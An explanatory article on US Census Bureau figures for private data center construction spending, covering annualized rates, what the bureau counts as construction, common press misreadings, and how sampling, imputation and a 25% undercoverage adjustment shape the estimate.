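# US data center construction spending and its record $85 billion annual pace

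## What the Census Bureau reported

Private spending on data center construction in the United States ran at an annual rate of $84.95 billion in August 2026, up 73% from $49.05 billion in August 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's monthly estimates of construction work. Data centers are buildings that hold the hardware for storing, processing and transmitting digital information. The August 2026 figure was a record when the bureau published it at the start of October. Some reports rounded it to $85 billion, including Downing's (2026) *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*.

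The $85 billion annual pace was a record when it was reported, but spending has since passed it. In *Data center boom stays red-hot*, Peck (2026) put the annual rate for October 2026 at $105.2 billion, 93.9% above a year earlier and 8% above September. The October data, released on December 1, showed the eleventh monthly increase in a row and the first rate above $100 billion.

### Value put in place

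The U.S. Census Bureau measures the value of construction put in place, which is the value of work done on site during a period, regardless of when the project began or the contractor was paid. Under the bureau's *Definitions of Construction*, a project's value includes the materials installed, labor, a share of equipment rental, the contractor's profit, architectural and engineering work, overhead, and the interest and taxes the owner pays during construction. It excludes the servers and racks later installed in the building. The monthly total is the sum of the work done that month on all projects under way.

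Suppose a company breaks ground in March on a data center that will cost $1.2 billion to build, with the work spread evenly over 24 months. The project adds $50 million to value put in place in March and in each of the next 23 months. A tally of construction starts, another common statistic, would count the whole $1.2 billion in March. August's figure for value put in place therefore covers work that crews did in August, much of it on projects that had begun long before. A newly announced campus adds nothing until work on it begins.

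### The annual rate

Nobody did $84.95 billion of data center construction in August. An annual rate (in full, a seasonally adjusted annual rate) is one month's spending, adjusted for the season and multiplied by 12. In simplified form:

annual rate = 12 × (work done in the month ÷ seasonal factor)

A month's seasonal factor is the amount of work normally done that month divided by the amount done in an average month. A month that normally sees 60% of the average has a factor of 0.6.

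Roads show best why the bureau bothers. The tables in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, April 2024* (2024) put highway and street work at $7.5 billion in January 2024 and $11.0 billion in April. That looks like a boom of nearly 50% in three months, but road crews always do more in April than in January. Once the bureau has allowed for this, the annual rates are $149.7 billion and $150.6 billion, which is to say that almost nothing had changed. (The implied seasonal factors are about 0.60 for January and 0.88 for April.)

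The season matters less for private offices, the category that includes data centers. Builders did $7.1 billion of private office work in April 2024, close to the $7.2 billion you get by dividing the annual rate of $86.0 billion by 12. In January they did $6.6 billion, compared with $7.1 billion by the same calculation. Dividing an annual rate by 12 therefore gives a fair estimate of a month's work, though it can be several percent too high in winter.

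For August 2026 the sum is $84.95 billion ÷ 12, or about $7.1 billion of work. For October it is about $8.8 billion.

Two trade outlets report the same series for December 2025, one as a monthly total and the other as an annualized rate. Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* gives roughly $3.5 billion for the month, while Construction Owners gives an annualized rate of $45 billion, or $3.75 billion a month. Both can be right, since the gap is about what one would expect between unadjusted and seasonally adjusted December figures.

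Spending over the twelve months to August must have totaled less than August's annual rate of $84.95 billion, because August was a record and every earlier month ran at a lower rate. If the rate had risen in a straight line from $49.05 billion to $84.95 billion, the total would have been around $67 billion. The real total was probably lower, since much of the climb came after May.

The annual rate multiplies one month's figure by 12 to show what a year of similar months would total. It is not a forecast, because it includes no information about orders, permits or plans. Within two months, the pace had risen to 24% above August's $85 billion.

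Multiplying by 12 is useful only for comparing a single month with yearly amounts, such as a company's annual budget or the output of the economy. It also magnifies one-month fluctuations, so a $500 million change in a month's adjusted spending moves the annual rate by $6 billion.

Growth rates can also be annualized. Obando (2026), in *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*, cited a calculation by Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, that data center spending had grown at a "217% annualized rate" since May. This rate is compounded, so if spending kept rising as fast as it did between May and September, it would reach 3.17 times its starting level after a year. That works out to a rise of about 47% over the four months, or some 10% a month. The 217% is not comparable with August's 73%, which is the change from the same month a year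 before, without compounding.

Axios (2026) confused annualized spending with year-over-year growth when it wrote that spending in July rose "at an annualized rate of nearly 60%" from July 2025. The 60% is already a change over twelve months, so it doesn't need to be annualized. The annualized figure was the level of spending, more than $75 billion, and the actual work done in July came to over $6 billion.

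### Two misreadings in the press

The most common mistake is to quote the dollar figure without the words "annual rate." The Real Deal's *Despite headwinds, data center construction hits record* (2026) did this in the line under its headline: "More than $50B spent on building in April." That amount is an annual rate, and the work done in April 2026 was closer to $4.2 billion. The body of the article mentions that the rates are annualized, but a reader who stops at the summary comes away with a number twelve times too large.

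The article's $50 billion figure for data centers must be an annual rate, not spending in a single month, because the article also puts data centers at 2.3% of all US construction spending. Total construction ran at an annual rate of $2,186.1 billion in September 2026, or about $182 billion a month, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Press Release* for that month. Spending $50 billion on data centers in one month would have been over a quarter of the total.

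A few months earlier, the same outlet, The Real Deal, had erred in the other direction when its *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction* (2026) reported spending of "more than $42 million" for October 2025. The figure is almost certainly a units error. The bureau's tables are in millions of dollars, so an entry of a little over 42,000 means $42 billion, but reading it as thousands gives $42 million. The article's figure for power construction, "nearly $140 million", also suggests a units error, since the bureau's tables for April 2024 put power at an annual rate of $135.7 billion.

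Correcting the units still leaves an annual rate. The sentence ought to have been that data center construction ran at an annual rate of more than $42 billion in October 2025, or about $3.5 billion of work in the month. (The bureau has since raised its figures for late 2025: October 2026's gain of 93.9% implies a rate of about $54 billion for October 2025.)

Neither error affects the percentages in the two articles. A growth rate or share is the same whether the figures are in millions or billions, monthly or annual, as long as both figures use the same units and time period. A report's percentages may still be usable when its dollar amounts look odd.

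### How data centers got their own line

The Census Bureau did not publish a separate figure for data centers until July 2024. Before then, it counted them as private office construction, together with corporate headquarters and bank branches. Joseph Politano, an economic analyst at Apricitas Economics, told Construction Owners that the bureau had presumed they were part of office buildings. This mattered little while data centers were a small part of the category. According to Peck, they made up 11% of private office spending before the pandemic.

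By 2024, the combined figure for private office and data center construction had become misleading. Contractors had been asking for a separate data center figure for years, and in June the U.S. Census Bureau announced in its April release that it would publish one, with estimates going back to January 2014. The first numbers came out on July 1. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Slips 0.1 Percent In May* (2024), Ken Simonson, the association's chief economist, credited the change to requests "by the association and others." He reported that private office construction as a whole had fallen 1.7% in the year to May 2024, with data center construction up 69% and spending on actual offices down 18.5%.

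In a column for NAIOP, a commercial real estate association, Simonson wrote that data centers made up $27 billion of the $82 billion in private office construction spending, both at annual rates. Those amounts imply that data center spending had risen by about $11 billion over the year, while spending on other private offices had fallen by about $12 billion. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the total showed little sign of either.

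The series begins in January 2014 at an annual rate of $1.64 billion, or roughly $137 million a month. The October 2026 rate is 64 times that, not adjusted for higher prices. Data centers now account for more than two-thirds of spending in the category where they were previously not reported separately.

The table lists the annual rates mentioned so far and their monthly equivalents (each rate divided by 12). The rates are as reported at the time. The bureau later revises its published figures, so measuring growth requires the current series.

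| Month | Annual rate as reported | One month's work, approximately | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $27 billion | $2.3 billion | NAIOP |
| October 2025 | more than $42 billion (units corrected) | $3.5 billion | The Real Deal |
| December 2025 | $45 billion | $3.8 billion | Construction Owners |
| April 2026 | more than $50 billion | $4.2 billion | The Real Deal |
| July 2026 | more than $75 billion | $6.3 billion | Axios |
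| August 2026 | $85 billion | $7.1 billion | Downing |
| October 2026 | $105.2 billion | $8.8 billion | Peck |

### Where to find the figures

The U.S. Census Bureau publishes each month's construction figures at 10 a.m. on the first working day of the second month after it, so August's figures come out at the start of October. The release is on the Construction Spending pages of the bureau's website, as a short text with a PDF and an Excel file. The text does not mention data centers. The September 2026 text covers total, private and public construction, with specific mention of housing, schools and highways.

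The data center series is in separate files on the same site, under "Historical Value Put in Place" in the data section. In his NAIOP column, Simonson directs readers to the files for private construction, where data centers are listed under office, beside "general" and "financial" offices.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Value Put in Place* page offers the monthly private series in two versions. The seasonally adjusted file contains the annual rates that news reports quote. The unadjusted file contains the estimated dollar value of work done in each month, so it is the one to use for stating how much work builders did in August, for example. For a calendar-year total, readers can use the annual files or add up the twelve unadjusted months. Adding up twelve annual rates gives a total about twelve times too big.

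The U.S. Census Bureau's *Press Release Dates for 2026 & 2027* lists January 4, 2027 for the November data and February 1 for the December data. The December release will include the first estimate of U.S. data center construction spending for all of 2026.

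## What counts as data center construction

The data center figure covers spending on what the U.S. Census Bureau defines as construction, for projects it classifies as privately owned data centers. It excludes servers because they aren't construction. A utility's new substation is construction, but the bureau counts it under power.

### The definitions

The bureau counts new buildings as construction, along with additions, alterations and conversions of old ones. It also counts site preparation and permanent outdoor work such as parking lots, sewers, lighting and utility connections. Mechanical and electrical installations, which cost far more than the walls in a data center, are included too. These cover plumbing, heating, electrical work, elevators, central air-conditioning, emergency backup power and similar building services.

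Construction spending includes costs that aren't visible on the site, such as the contractor's profit, design fees and interest. A $1 billion loan held at 6% through a year of building adds $60 million in interest to the project's value.

Land, maintenance and repairs do not count. The bureau also leaves out equipment that prepares a structure for a specific use. Its examples include pews in churches, X-ray machines in hospitals and "racks or servers in data centers." Replacing a complete roof or heating system does count, so replacing a data center's whole cooling plant should too, while fixing one failed chiller should not.

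Owners of private projects apply these rules when they fill in a form, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Progress Reporting Survey* (2018). It splits a project's budget into four parts:

- payments to contractors
- materials and labor that the owner supplies
- design, overhead, interest and taxes
- other capital spending, which is where equipment and furniture go

The owner's monthly report covers only the first two parts. According to the methodology in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Spending*, the bureau then scales up the reported spending to account for design and the other costs in the third part. An architect's fee therefore enters the figure gradually during construction, even if the architect finished the design before work began. The figure excludes everything in the fourth part.

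The form dates from 2018 but is still a fair guide. When the U.S. Census Bureau applied in 2024 to keep using its survey forms, it stated in *Construction Progress Reporting Surveys* that it had removed no data items since the previous application.

### Is it the cost of "shells"?

Press descriptions of the figure are often narrower than the definitions. Axios wrote that it covers only the "massive warehouse-like structures," or shells, that companies later fill with servers. Building Design+Construction called it "only structural construction," and Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026) describes it as the cost of "building the physical structures." All three are right that the figure excludes servers, but the floor, walls and roof account for only roughly a tenth of the spending it covers.

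The best evidence for this is *Data centre construction cost trends*, a report by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend. It gives average shares of building cost for US data centers, with separate figures for the usual air-cooled kind and the denser, liquid-cooled kind designed for AI.

| Part of the building cost | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical systems, including equipment | 54% | 48% |
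| Mechanical systems, including equipment | 22% | 33% |
| Core, shell and architectural work | 14% | 9% |
| General contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | 10% |

Electrical and mechanical systems make up 76% of the cost of an air-cooled data center and 81% of a liquid-cooled one. If spending at August's annual rate of $84.95 billion had the same mix, about $65 billion to $69 billion would go to those systems and $8 billion to $12 billion to the shell.

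That calculation is rough. Turner & Townsend's cost model excludes site works, utility works and professional fees, according to its *Methodology*, and the Census Bureau counts at least some of these. Including them would make the shell's share even smaller. However, crews build the structure before installing most of the switchgear and chillers, so when construction is growing fast, more of the projects under way are at the shell stage. The shell's share of one month's work could then be well above 14%, though it is unlikely to be close to 100%.

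ConstructConnect's *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly* (2026) uses Turner & Townsend's shares, so it does not independently confirm them. A separate guide by the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, as reported in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, puts power infrastructure at 21% of the cost of a new center, excluding chips. That is less than half of Turner & Townsend's electrical share, probably because the two firms define their categories differently. Power is still the largest single item in the guide.

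Part of the confusion arises because "shell" has more than one meaning. The property firm JLL (2025) publishes costs for the "shell and core" of a 50-megawatt data center, without land or IT equipment, and adds 10% if the center is liquid-cooled. Since the type of cooling affects the cost, JLL's "shell and core" presumably includes the mechanical systems. In Turner & Townsend's table, "shell" is the line worth 9% to 14%. Someone who calls the Census figure the cost of shells may mean either. "The cost of a data center ready for its servers" is a safer description.

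### Power plants, substations and lines

Some developers build a gas power plant next to the data center. The bureau lists gas-fired plants under power in its definitions and gives each project a single code for its type, so it should count a plant built as a separate project as power construction.

It's less clear how a plant and a data center are classified when a developer reports them as one project. With a single code, the whole project would presumably go under data centers. The U.S. Census Bureau has classified private nonresidential projects by their "end usage" since 1993, according to a notice on its *Construction Spending* pages, so one could argue that a plant whose only customer is a data center should be classified with it. The bureau already counts a college's power plant as educational construction. But the data center definition has no such provision, so power is the better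 guess for the plant.

The turbines and generators in the plant may not count anywhere in construction spending. The U.S. Census Bureau's form for public projects, *Construction Progress Reporting Survey* (2015), excludes "primary power producing machinery such as generators, reactors, and steam engines" for power plants. The private form also lists generators as excluded production machinery, apparently in the instructions for industrial structures. If that exclusion applies to private power plants, a gas plant adds its foundations, buildings, pipes and wiring to construction spending, but not its most expensive machines.

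Backup generators are a harder case because the definitions explicitly include emergency backup power. The bureau probably intends to treat a generator that runs all day to supply power as production machinery and one kept for outages as a building service, which would make the two rules compatible. However, the private form doesn't list backup power among the building services owners should include, so an owner who read only the form might not report the generators.

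The definitions put substations, transformers and transmission lines under power, so when a utility builds them for a data center, the spending counts as power construction. A data center's new power line may not show up in the figures for the month when crews string it, because the bureau relies on regulated electric utilities' annual reports of capital spending and uses annual forecasts until those reports arrive.

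The private form includes utility connections and fixed structures that "the project owner builds within the property lines." A substation that the developer builds on its own land as part of the project therefore probably counts as data center construction. Two campuses with identical substations could then contribute different amounts to the figure, depending on who built the substations.

### Factory-built and owner-bought equipment

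Builders increasingly assemble data centers from large pieces made elsewhere. SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of LEGO Datacenters* describes electrical rooms that arrive already wired and entire data halls delivered by truck. The research firm tracks more than 1,000 sites that use some form of these methods, with a combined capacity of over 61 gigawatts.

The Census Bureau's definitions mostly settle how to count prefabricated parts. Value put in place includes the cost of materials "installed or erected" at the site, so a $20 million electrical room built in a factory adds $20 million when crews install it and nothing before then. That amount includes the wages of the factory workers who wired it. The bureau excludes manufactured housing from its count of new houses, but it has no similar exclusion for data centers. If a data hall arrives with its racks already inside, the owner should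 subtract their cost, because racks are excluded no matter who installs them. It is unknown how carefully owners do this.

Technology companies also buy equipment directly for contractors to install, which does not exclude it from the figure. On the form for private projects, owners report the cost of construction materials they supply, and the bureau adds this to what they pay contractors. Transformers, switchgear and chillers should count because they belong to the building's electrical and cooling systems. But an accountant might see them as "equipment" and record them under other capital spending, which would leave them out. Liquid cooling is also hard to classify. Pumps and pipes that serve the whole building look like construction, while parts inside the racks look like IT equipment.

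### Conversions, government centers and "computer centers"

Converting an old warehouse into a data center counts as construction under the bureau's definitions. The price paid for the warehouse doesn't count, since the form excludes land and existing structures. The bureau's rule about end usage implies that the work is classified under data centers, not warehouses, though the definitions have no rule for a building that changes its use.

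The Census Bureau classifies construction spending as public or private by who owns the building during construction, even if it is sold later. Spending on a data center that a federal agency owns while contractors build it is public, so it is not included in the $84.95 billion. If a private developer builds the center and leases it to the agency, the spending is private.

The bureau's definitions also place some computing buildings in other categories. The bureau counts all buildings at manufacturing sites as manufacturing, which would presumably include a data center on the grounds of a chip factory. It also still lists "computer centers" under general offices, without explaining how they differ from data centers. The phrase is most likely left over from when the bureau counted data centers as offices, but this is a guess.

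If some data centers are counted as general offices, the data center figure is too low, but the error can't be very large. Peck put spending on offices other than data centers at an annual rate of $45.9 billion in October 2026, and that total also includes every new headquarters, non-medical professional building and bank branch in the country.

### Sorting a $10 billion campus

Suppose a company announces a $10 billion data center campus with its own gas plant. The budget below is invented, but its main items resemble those in a cost model by the research group Epoch AI, which covers servers and networking, the facility, substations, outside cabling and land. The building costs $2 billion, divided in the proportions Turner & Townsend gives for a liquid-cooled data center. A utility builds the substation and power line at the company's expense, and the gas plant is a separate project.

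| Budget line | Cost ($ million) | Where it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site preparation, roads and parking | 90 | Data center | Definitions |
| Shell and architectural work | 180 | Data center | Definitions |
| Electrical systems, except backup generators | 760 | Data center | Definitions |
| Backup generators | 200 | Data center | Definitions, but owners may omit them |
| Cooling and other mechanical systems | 660 | Data center | Definitions |
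| Contractor's site costs and profit | 200 | Data center | Definitions |
| Architects and engineers | 80 | Data center | Definitions |
| Interest and taxes during construction | 130 | Data center | Definitions |
| Gas plant: foundations, buildings, pipes and wiring | 250 | Power | Inference |
| Utility's substation and power line | 150 | Power | Definitions |
| Fiber-optic line to the campus | 50 | Communication | Inference |
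| Gas plant: turbines and generators | 350 | Nowhere | Inference |
| Servers, storage and racks | 6,000 | Nowhere | Definitions |
| Network equipment | 700 | Nowhere | Inference |
| Land | 100 | Nowhere | Definitions |
| Furniture, first year's maintenance, unspent contingency fund | 100 | Nowhere | Definitions and form |

| Total | Cost ($ million) | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as data center construction | 2,300 | 23% |
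| Counted in another category | 450 | 4.5% |
| Not counted | 7,250 | 72.5% |
| Whole budget | 10,000 | 100% |

Less than a quarter of the announced sum counts as data center construction spending, which is close to an estimate in Axios that construction makes up roughly 20% of a data center's full cost. The shell accounts for $180 million, or about 8% of the counted amount.

The doubtful items change the data center share by a few hundred million dollars. It drops to $2.1 billion if the owner leaves out the backup generators, and rises to $2.9 billion if the owner instead reports the gas plant, including its turbines, as part of the data center. Servers involve far more money than any of these items, and the definitions are clear about whether to count them.

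The spending is also spread over the construction period. If crews do the $2.3 billion of work evenly over two years, the campus adds about $96 million to each month's spending. A project announced at $10 billion would therefore raise the annual rate by only $1.15 billion.

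## How the Census Bureau estimates the figure and how uncertain it is

To add $96 million to a month's data center spending for a campus like the one above, the Census Bureau needs to know how much work crews did there, but it lacks that information for most private projects. In 2025, owners' reports supplied about 22% of the estimated value of private nonresidential construction. The bureau imputed the other 78% by assuming that unreported projects progressed like the reported ones.

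### How a project enters the survey

The bureau gets its lists of projects from Dodge Data & Analytics, a company that tracks construction. Dodge's *January update on Census housing starts and construction put in place spending* describes the company's data on commercial construction starts as "a primary input" to the bureau's spending figures. Dodge's own count of data center starts is therefore not an independent check on those figures, since a project missing from Dodge's lists would probably be missing from both.

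Each month the bureau draws a sample of the newly listed private projects worth $75,000 or more. The larger the project, the likelier it is to be picked. These are the rates that the U.S. Census Bureau gives for private offices, including data centers:

| Value on Dodge's list | Share of projects selected | Projects each one represents |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | virtually all | 1 |
| $10 million to $99 million | 1 in 2 | 2 |
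| $5 million to $9.9 million | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| $750,000 to $4.9 million | 1 in 8 | 8 |
| $250,000 to $749,000 | 1 in 33 | 33 |
| $75,000 to $249,000 | 1 in 53 | 53 |

Until January 2023, the bureau's sample included every project of $10 million or more. The bureau then raised that threshold to $100 million and lowered the sampling rates for small projects to reduce its workload. The estimate for data centers probably lost little precision, because most of the spending is on campuses well above the new threshold.

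The owner of a selected project receives the form described earlier, which also asks for the start date and expected completion date. The U.S. Census Bureau then asks every month for the value of the work done until the project is finished. It estimates that reporting takes 30 minutes the first month and 10 minutes each later month, and it accepts estimates from owners who don't have exact records. The bureau has about three weeks to collect each month's reports and uses emails, automated calls and interviewers to follow up on late ones.

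### How many owners answer

Owners don't have to answer the U.S. Census Bureau's survey. For private nonresidential construction in 2025, the average unit response rate, which is the share of projects whose owners reported, was 17.9%. The average imputation rate, the share of the estimated value that the bureau had to fill in, was 77.8%. The imputation rate was much lower for public projects, at 38.6% for state and local construction and 37.5% for federal.

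The bureau does not publish such rates for data centers or offices. The rates for data centers could be better or worse than the average. They could also change abruptly when one company starts or stops reporting, because a few companies own many of the largest sites.

Response has fallen a long way since 2010, as the bureau's successive applications to keep running the survey show:

| Period or year of application | Response by number of private projects | Response by value |
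|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 64% | not given |
| 2016 | 48% | not given |
| 2021 | 23% | 31% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 24% | 29% |
| 2025 (from the methodology) | 17.9% | 22.2% |

The U.S. Census Bureau called the 2010 rate "current" without saying how long it had waited for reports. The 2016, 2021 and 2024 rates allow three months for collection. The methodology doesn't give the basis for the 2025 rate, so part of the latest drop may come from a difference in measurement. The fall from 64% to about a quarter is too large to explain that way.

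Refusals are the main cause of nonresponse. In its 2024 application, the U.S. Census Bureau put refusals at about 44% of all sample cases, public and private. Among private nonresidential owners who hadn't refused, 65% reported. The bureau had also stopped sending monthly surveys for some 10,000 cases because the respondent had refused, either for that project or for an earlier one. A developer that refuses once may therefore get no monthly surveys for its later campuses either. The law keeps responses confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon or Meta takes part.

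Some owners who won't report every month will still give the bureau a project's total cost once. In the year to April 2024, the bureau had total costs for 56% of private nonresidential construction by value, but monthly reports for only 29%. It therefore had to estimate only the pace of the work for roughly a quarter of the value, and both the total cost and the pace for the remaining 44%.

### Filling in the missing reports

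Suppose the developer of a data center that Dodge lists at $1.8 billion never replies to the bureau. The bureau still needs a start date, a total cost and the amount of work done this month.

When a data center's owner does not report a start date, the Census Bureau estimates it using another recently selected project of similar value and broadly similar type whose owner did report one. If that project started two months before the bureau selected it, the bureau assumes the data center also started two months before being selected.

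To estimate a data center's total cost, the Census Bureau compares the costs that owners reported for projects finished in the past survey year with the values on Dodge's list. If projects listed at $9 billion actually cost $10 billion, the bureau multiplies the data center's listed value by 10/9, so a listed value of $1.8 billion becomes an estimate of $2 billion.

The monthly work comes from a ratio:

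imputed work = total cost × the larger of (y ÷ x) and 0.01

Here y is the work done that month on reporting projects of similar size and age, and x is the total cost of those projects. If eight such projects have a total cost of $8 billion and their owners report $400 million of work, the ratio is 5%, so the estimate for the $2 billion data center is $100 million of work that month.

That is the version for a project with a reported start date. Without one, the bureau can't be sure the project is still under way, so it adds the cost of similar projects that are already complete to x. If those cost $2 billion, the ratio falls to $400 million ÷ $10 billion, or 4%, and our data center gets $80 million. (The examples below keep the simpler 5%.)

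The 0.01 is a floor of 1% a month. The Census Bureau publishes the average pace of work on private nonresidential projects of $100 million or more that finished in 2024 and 2025. Crews do 2.9% of the work in the first month, and the pace peaks at 4.6% a month about nine months to a year after the start. It drops below 1% only after month 28, when the average project is 93% complete. From then on, the floor would put estimated spending on a $2 billion project at $20 million a month, even if reporting projects of the same age were doing less.

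One effect of the floor is to let unreported projects count as complete, though the bureau doesn't explain why it has one. The bureau treats a project as complete once its monthly values add up to 101.5% of the total cost. A project that followed the average pattern exactly would stop at 100% and never count as complete. With the floor adding 1% a month from month 29, it reaches 101.5% about nine months later.

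None of these monthly values is final when first published, which is one reason published figures change, sometimes by a lot. The bureau recalculates each missing month for the next 24 months, using reports that have arrived since. If late reports raise the ratio for August from 5% to 5.4%, the estimate of the data center's August work rises from $100 million to $108 million, even though its owner still hasn't reported anything. After 24 months, the bureau stops recalculating the value.

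### Why data centers may not fit the pattern

When the bureau estimates a project's missing monthly figure, it groups projects by size and age but not by type of building. Its estimate for a data center can therefore be based on the progress of hospitals, warehouses and factories. Including all types of building gives the bureau more reports to draw on than using data centers alone, and it works well if large buildings all go up at about the same speed.

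If they don't, the imputed spending comes at the wrong time. Take a $2 billion data center that crews complete at an even pace in 18 months, and suppose the bureau imputes its progress from the average pattern for large projects:

| Time since start | Work actually done | Work imputed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1.33 billion | $0.94 billion |
| 18 months | $2.00 billion | $1.41 billion |

After a year, the imputed figure is almost $400 million below the value of the work done. When construction ends, nearly $600 million of the work has yet to enter the statistics, and it is added gradually over the following months. If data centers are built faster than other large buildings, the bureau's figure would be too low while construction is accelerating and too high for a while after it slows. A project that stops halfway could also keep adding imputed spending if nobody tells the bureau. These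 effects are inferred from the method, and the bureau has published no test of them for data centers.

Errors in a project's total cost would be more serious, because they don't cancel out over the life of the project. The most worrying possibility is that a listed value includes servers. In the campus budget above, only $2.3 billion of the announced $10 billion was for data center construction. Owners who fill in the form exclude the equipment, but when an owner doesn't respond, the bureau relies on Dodge's value and the correction from completed projects. We don't know whether the figure includes any server costs as a result. Dodge may well exclude them, and the correction would remove an average excess, but not one specific to the newest and largest sites.

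### From one project to the national figure

To estimate the national total, the bureau multiplies the value of each project's monthly work by several factors. One, the basic weight, is the number of projects that the project represents, as in the first table. Another adds design and similar costs, as described earlier. A third, 0.99, adjusts for projects that appear on the lists twice.

The bureau also applies an outlier factor to projects that turn out to be far bigger than their listing. For example, Dodge might list a data center at $60 million, and the bureau might select it as one of every two projects of that size. If the owner then reports a total cost of $900 million, the project's weight of 2 would count it as $1.8 billion of construction, as if there were a second project that large, which there probably isn't. The outlier factor reduces that effect. It applies only to projects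 that could have been left out of the sample, so it doesn't affect those listed at $100 million or more, which are always included.

Finally, the bureau raises its private nonresidential estimates by 25% to account for projects missing from its lists. The table shows the whole calculation for two invented projects, ignoring seasonal adjustment. It includes an assumed 10% increase for design, interest and similar costs, about the same proportion as in the campus budget.

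| Step | $2 billion data center, no report | $40 million data center, owner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Work this month | $100 million (imputed) | $3 million |
| Basic weight | × 1 | × 2 |
| Outlier factor | × 1 | × 1 |
| Design and other costs | × 1.10 | × 1.10 |
| Duplicates | × 0.99 | × 0.99 |
| Undercoverage adjustment | × 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Added to the month's spending | $136 million | $8.2 million |
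| Added to the annual rate | $1.63 billion | $98 million |

About 52 projects like the first one would produce August's entire annual rate of $84.95 billion, so the figure could depend heavily on how well the bureau estimates a few dozen very large sites.

### Does the 25% adjustment suit data centers?

Dividing August's $85 billion annual rate by 1.25 removes the undercoverage adjustment and leaves $68 billion, so the adjustment accounts for $17 billion. If data centers had the average imputation rate for private nonresidential construction, about $15 billion of the $68 billion would come from owners' reports, and the Census Bureau would have imputed the other $53 billion.

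The 25% comes from an evaluation in which the U.S. Census Bureau compared Dodge's lists with a sample of projects that had received permits. The bureau doesn't date the evaluation in its methodology, but it warns that it estimated its adjustments from fixed periods, so they don't reflect later changes in the share of projects missing from the lists.

Adding 25% for missing projects is probably too much for data centers today, though this too is an inference. Dodge could miss a contractor refitting a dentist's office, but it is unlikely to miss a billion-dollar campus that needs zoning approval, a grid connection and more than a thousand workers. If missing projects added only 5% to data center spending, August's annual rate would have been about $71 billion.

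Coverage can vary widely by type of construction. The bureau's adjustments for state and local projects range from 20% for schools to 485% for power. The bureau calculated them by surveying 4,026 government agencies for an independent list of projects, according to its *Summary of the State and Local Undercoverage Evaluation (SLUE)*. It applies a single percentage to all private nonresidential construction, from churches to data centers.

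However, Dodge's list can include a large campus but miss part of it, such as a third building or later work inside an existing data center. Some of the 25% may make up for gaps like these.

A constant 25% adjustment doesn't affect growth rates, because it raises both months by the same proportion. But if coverage has changed, the growth rate will be off. Suppose missing projects would have added 20% to data center spending in August 2025 but only 10% in August 2026, because more of the work had moved to giant sites. True growth would then be 59% rather than 73%.

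### What the margins of error cover

The Census Bureau publishes a margin of error with many of its estimates. *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), for instance, reports that private nonresidential construction was 1.1% above August, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. These margins give 90% confidence intervals, which "account only for sampling variability," or how much the estimate might have differed if the random sample had included different projects.

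This sampling error is small for private offices. The standard error was 1.0% of the September estimate, and the 39.5% increase in spending from a year earlier had a 90% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The bureau gives no margin for data centers, but the office figures imply a rough upper limit. The standard error on September's $145.6 billion for private offices was about $1.5 billion. Even if all of that error came from data centers, which ran at about $97 billion, it would be 1.5% of their total, for a 90% margin of around 2.5%.

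The Census Bureau's 2024 application gives target standard errors of 35% and 50% for subcategories within the main types of construction. These were targets for designing the sample, not measurements of its actual error. The standard error for data centers should be much lower, because so much of the spending is on projects that the bureau selects automatically.

Because the bureau samples virtually all projects of $100 million or more, the published margin reflects little of the uncertainty about them. The bureau's formula multiplies each size group's contribution to the variance by 1 − f, where f is the share of the group's projects in the sample. For these projects, f is virtually 1, so the contribution is virtually zero. But the bureau may have imputed most of their monthly work, and even a large error there would add next to nothing to the margin.

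The missing error can be substantial. In the earlier example, eight reporting projects with a total cost of $8 billion had $400 million of work, a ratio of 5%. If unreported projects in the same group cost $32 billion, the bureau would impute $1.6 billion of work to them. If one of the eight owners then corrected a report from $50 million to $130 million, the ratio would rise to 6% and the imputed work would rise by $320 million. The $80 million correction would therefore raise the month's estimate by $400 million. After the adjustments for duplicates and undercoverage, and multiplied by 12, the increase would be $5.9 billion at an annual rate. Only part of the increase would be in data centers, because the group includes other kinds of building.

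The Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment diagnostics list an irregular component of 4.41 for data centers, compared with 1.94 for private offices as a whole. As these tables are usually read, irregular movements change data center spending by an average of 4.4% from one month to the next, more than the 2.6% average change in the underlying trend. The bureau advises that it can take up to eight months to establish a trend in a specific category of construction.

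### The bureau's study of nonresponse

Even when response is low, imputation gets the total about right if owners who don't answer build at the same pace as those who do. The bureau used data from March 2015 to May 2017 to examine whether the two groups differ.

It found that projects of $10 million or more, which were selected automatically at the time, were more likely to respond than smaller ones, but their reports covered a smaller share of their total value. The natural explanation is that the very largest projects were the least likely to report. If that still holds, it is a problem for the data center figures, where the very largest projects matter most.

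The bureau had listed values for all projects, so it also compared the values of those that responded with the values of the full set. It found bias that made estimates too high in most categories but too low in manufacturing. Power, health care and religious buildings were among the worst affected. The study did not single out offices for bias, and it had no separate result for data centers.

The bureau writes that its imputation would "ideally" eliminate the bias, and grouping projects by size should remove some of it. But the study compared projects by size, not by the speed of construction. The bureau can't observe the monthly progress of projects whose owners don't report it, so the study didn't test the main assumption behind the imputation. The study also predates most of the data center boom, and response has fallen since.

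According to its 2024 application, the Census Bureau has been researching a model that would replace monthly reports by spreading a project's total cost over its life using typical patterns. The bureau already does this for single-family houses. It is also exploring whether satellite images and machine learning could track construction directly, which for data centers would at least show whether a building is going up.

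### Manufacturing has an outside check

The bureau adjusts its monthly estimates of private manufacturing construction to match the level of spending in its Annual Capital Expenditures Survey, which asks companies what they spent on buildings and equipment. The most recent year used for this benchmarking is 2017, and the bureau carries the correction forward from there. It describes no such check for data centers, so if imputation or the 25% adjustment introduced an error, it would go uncorrected.

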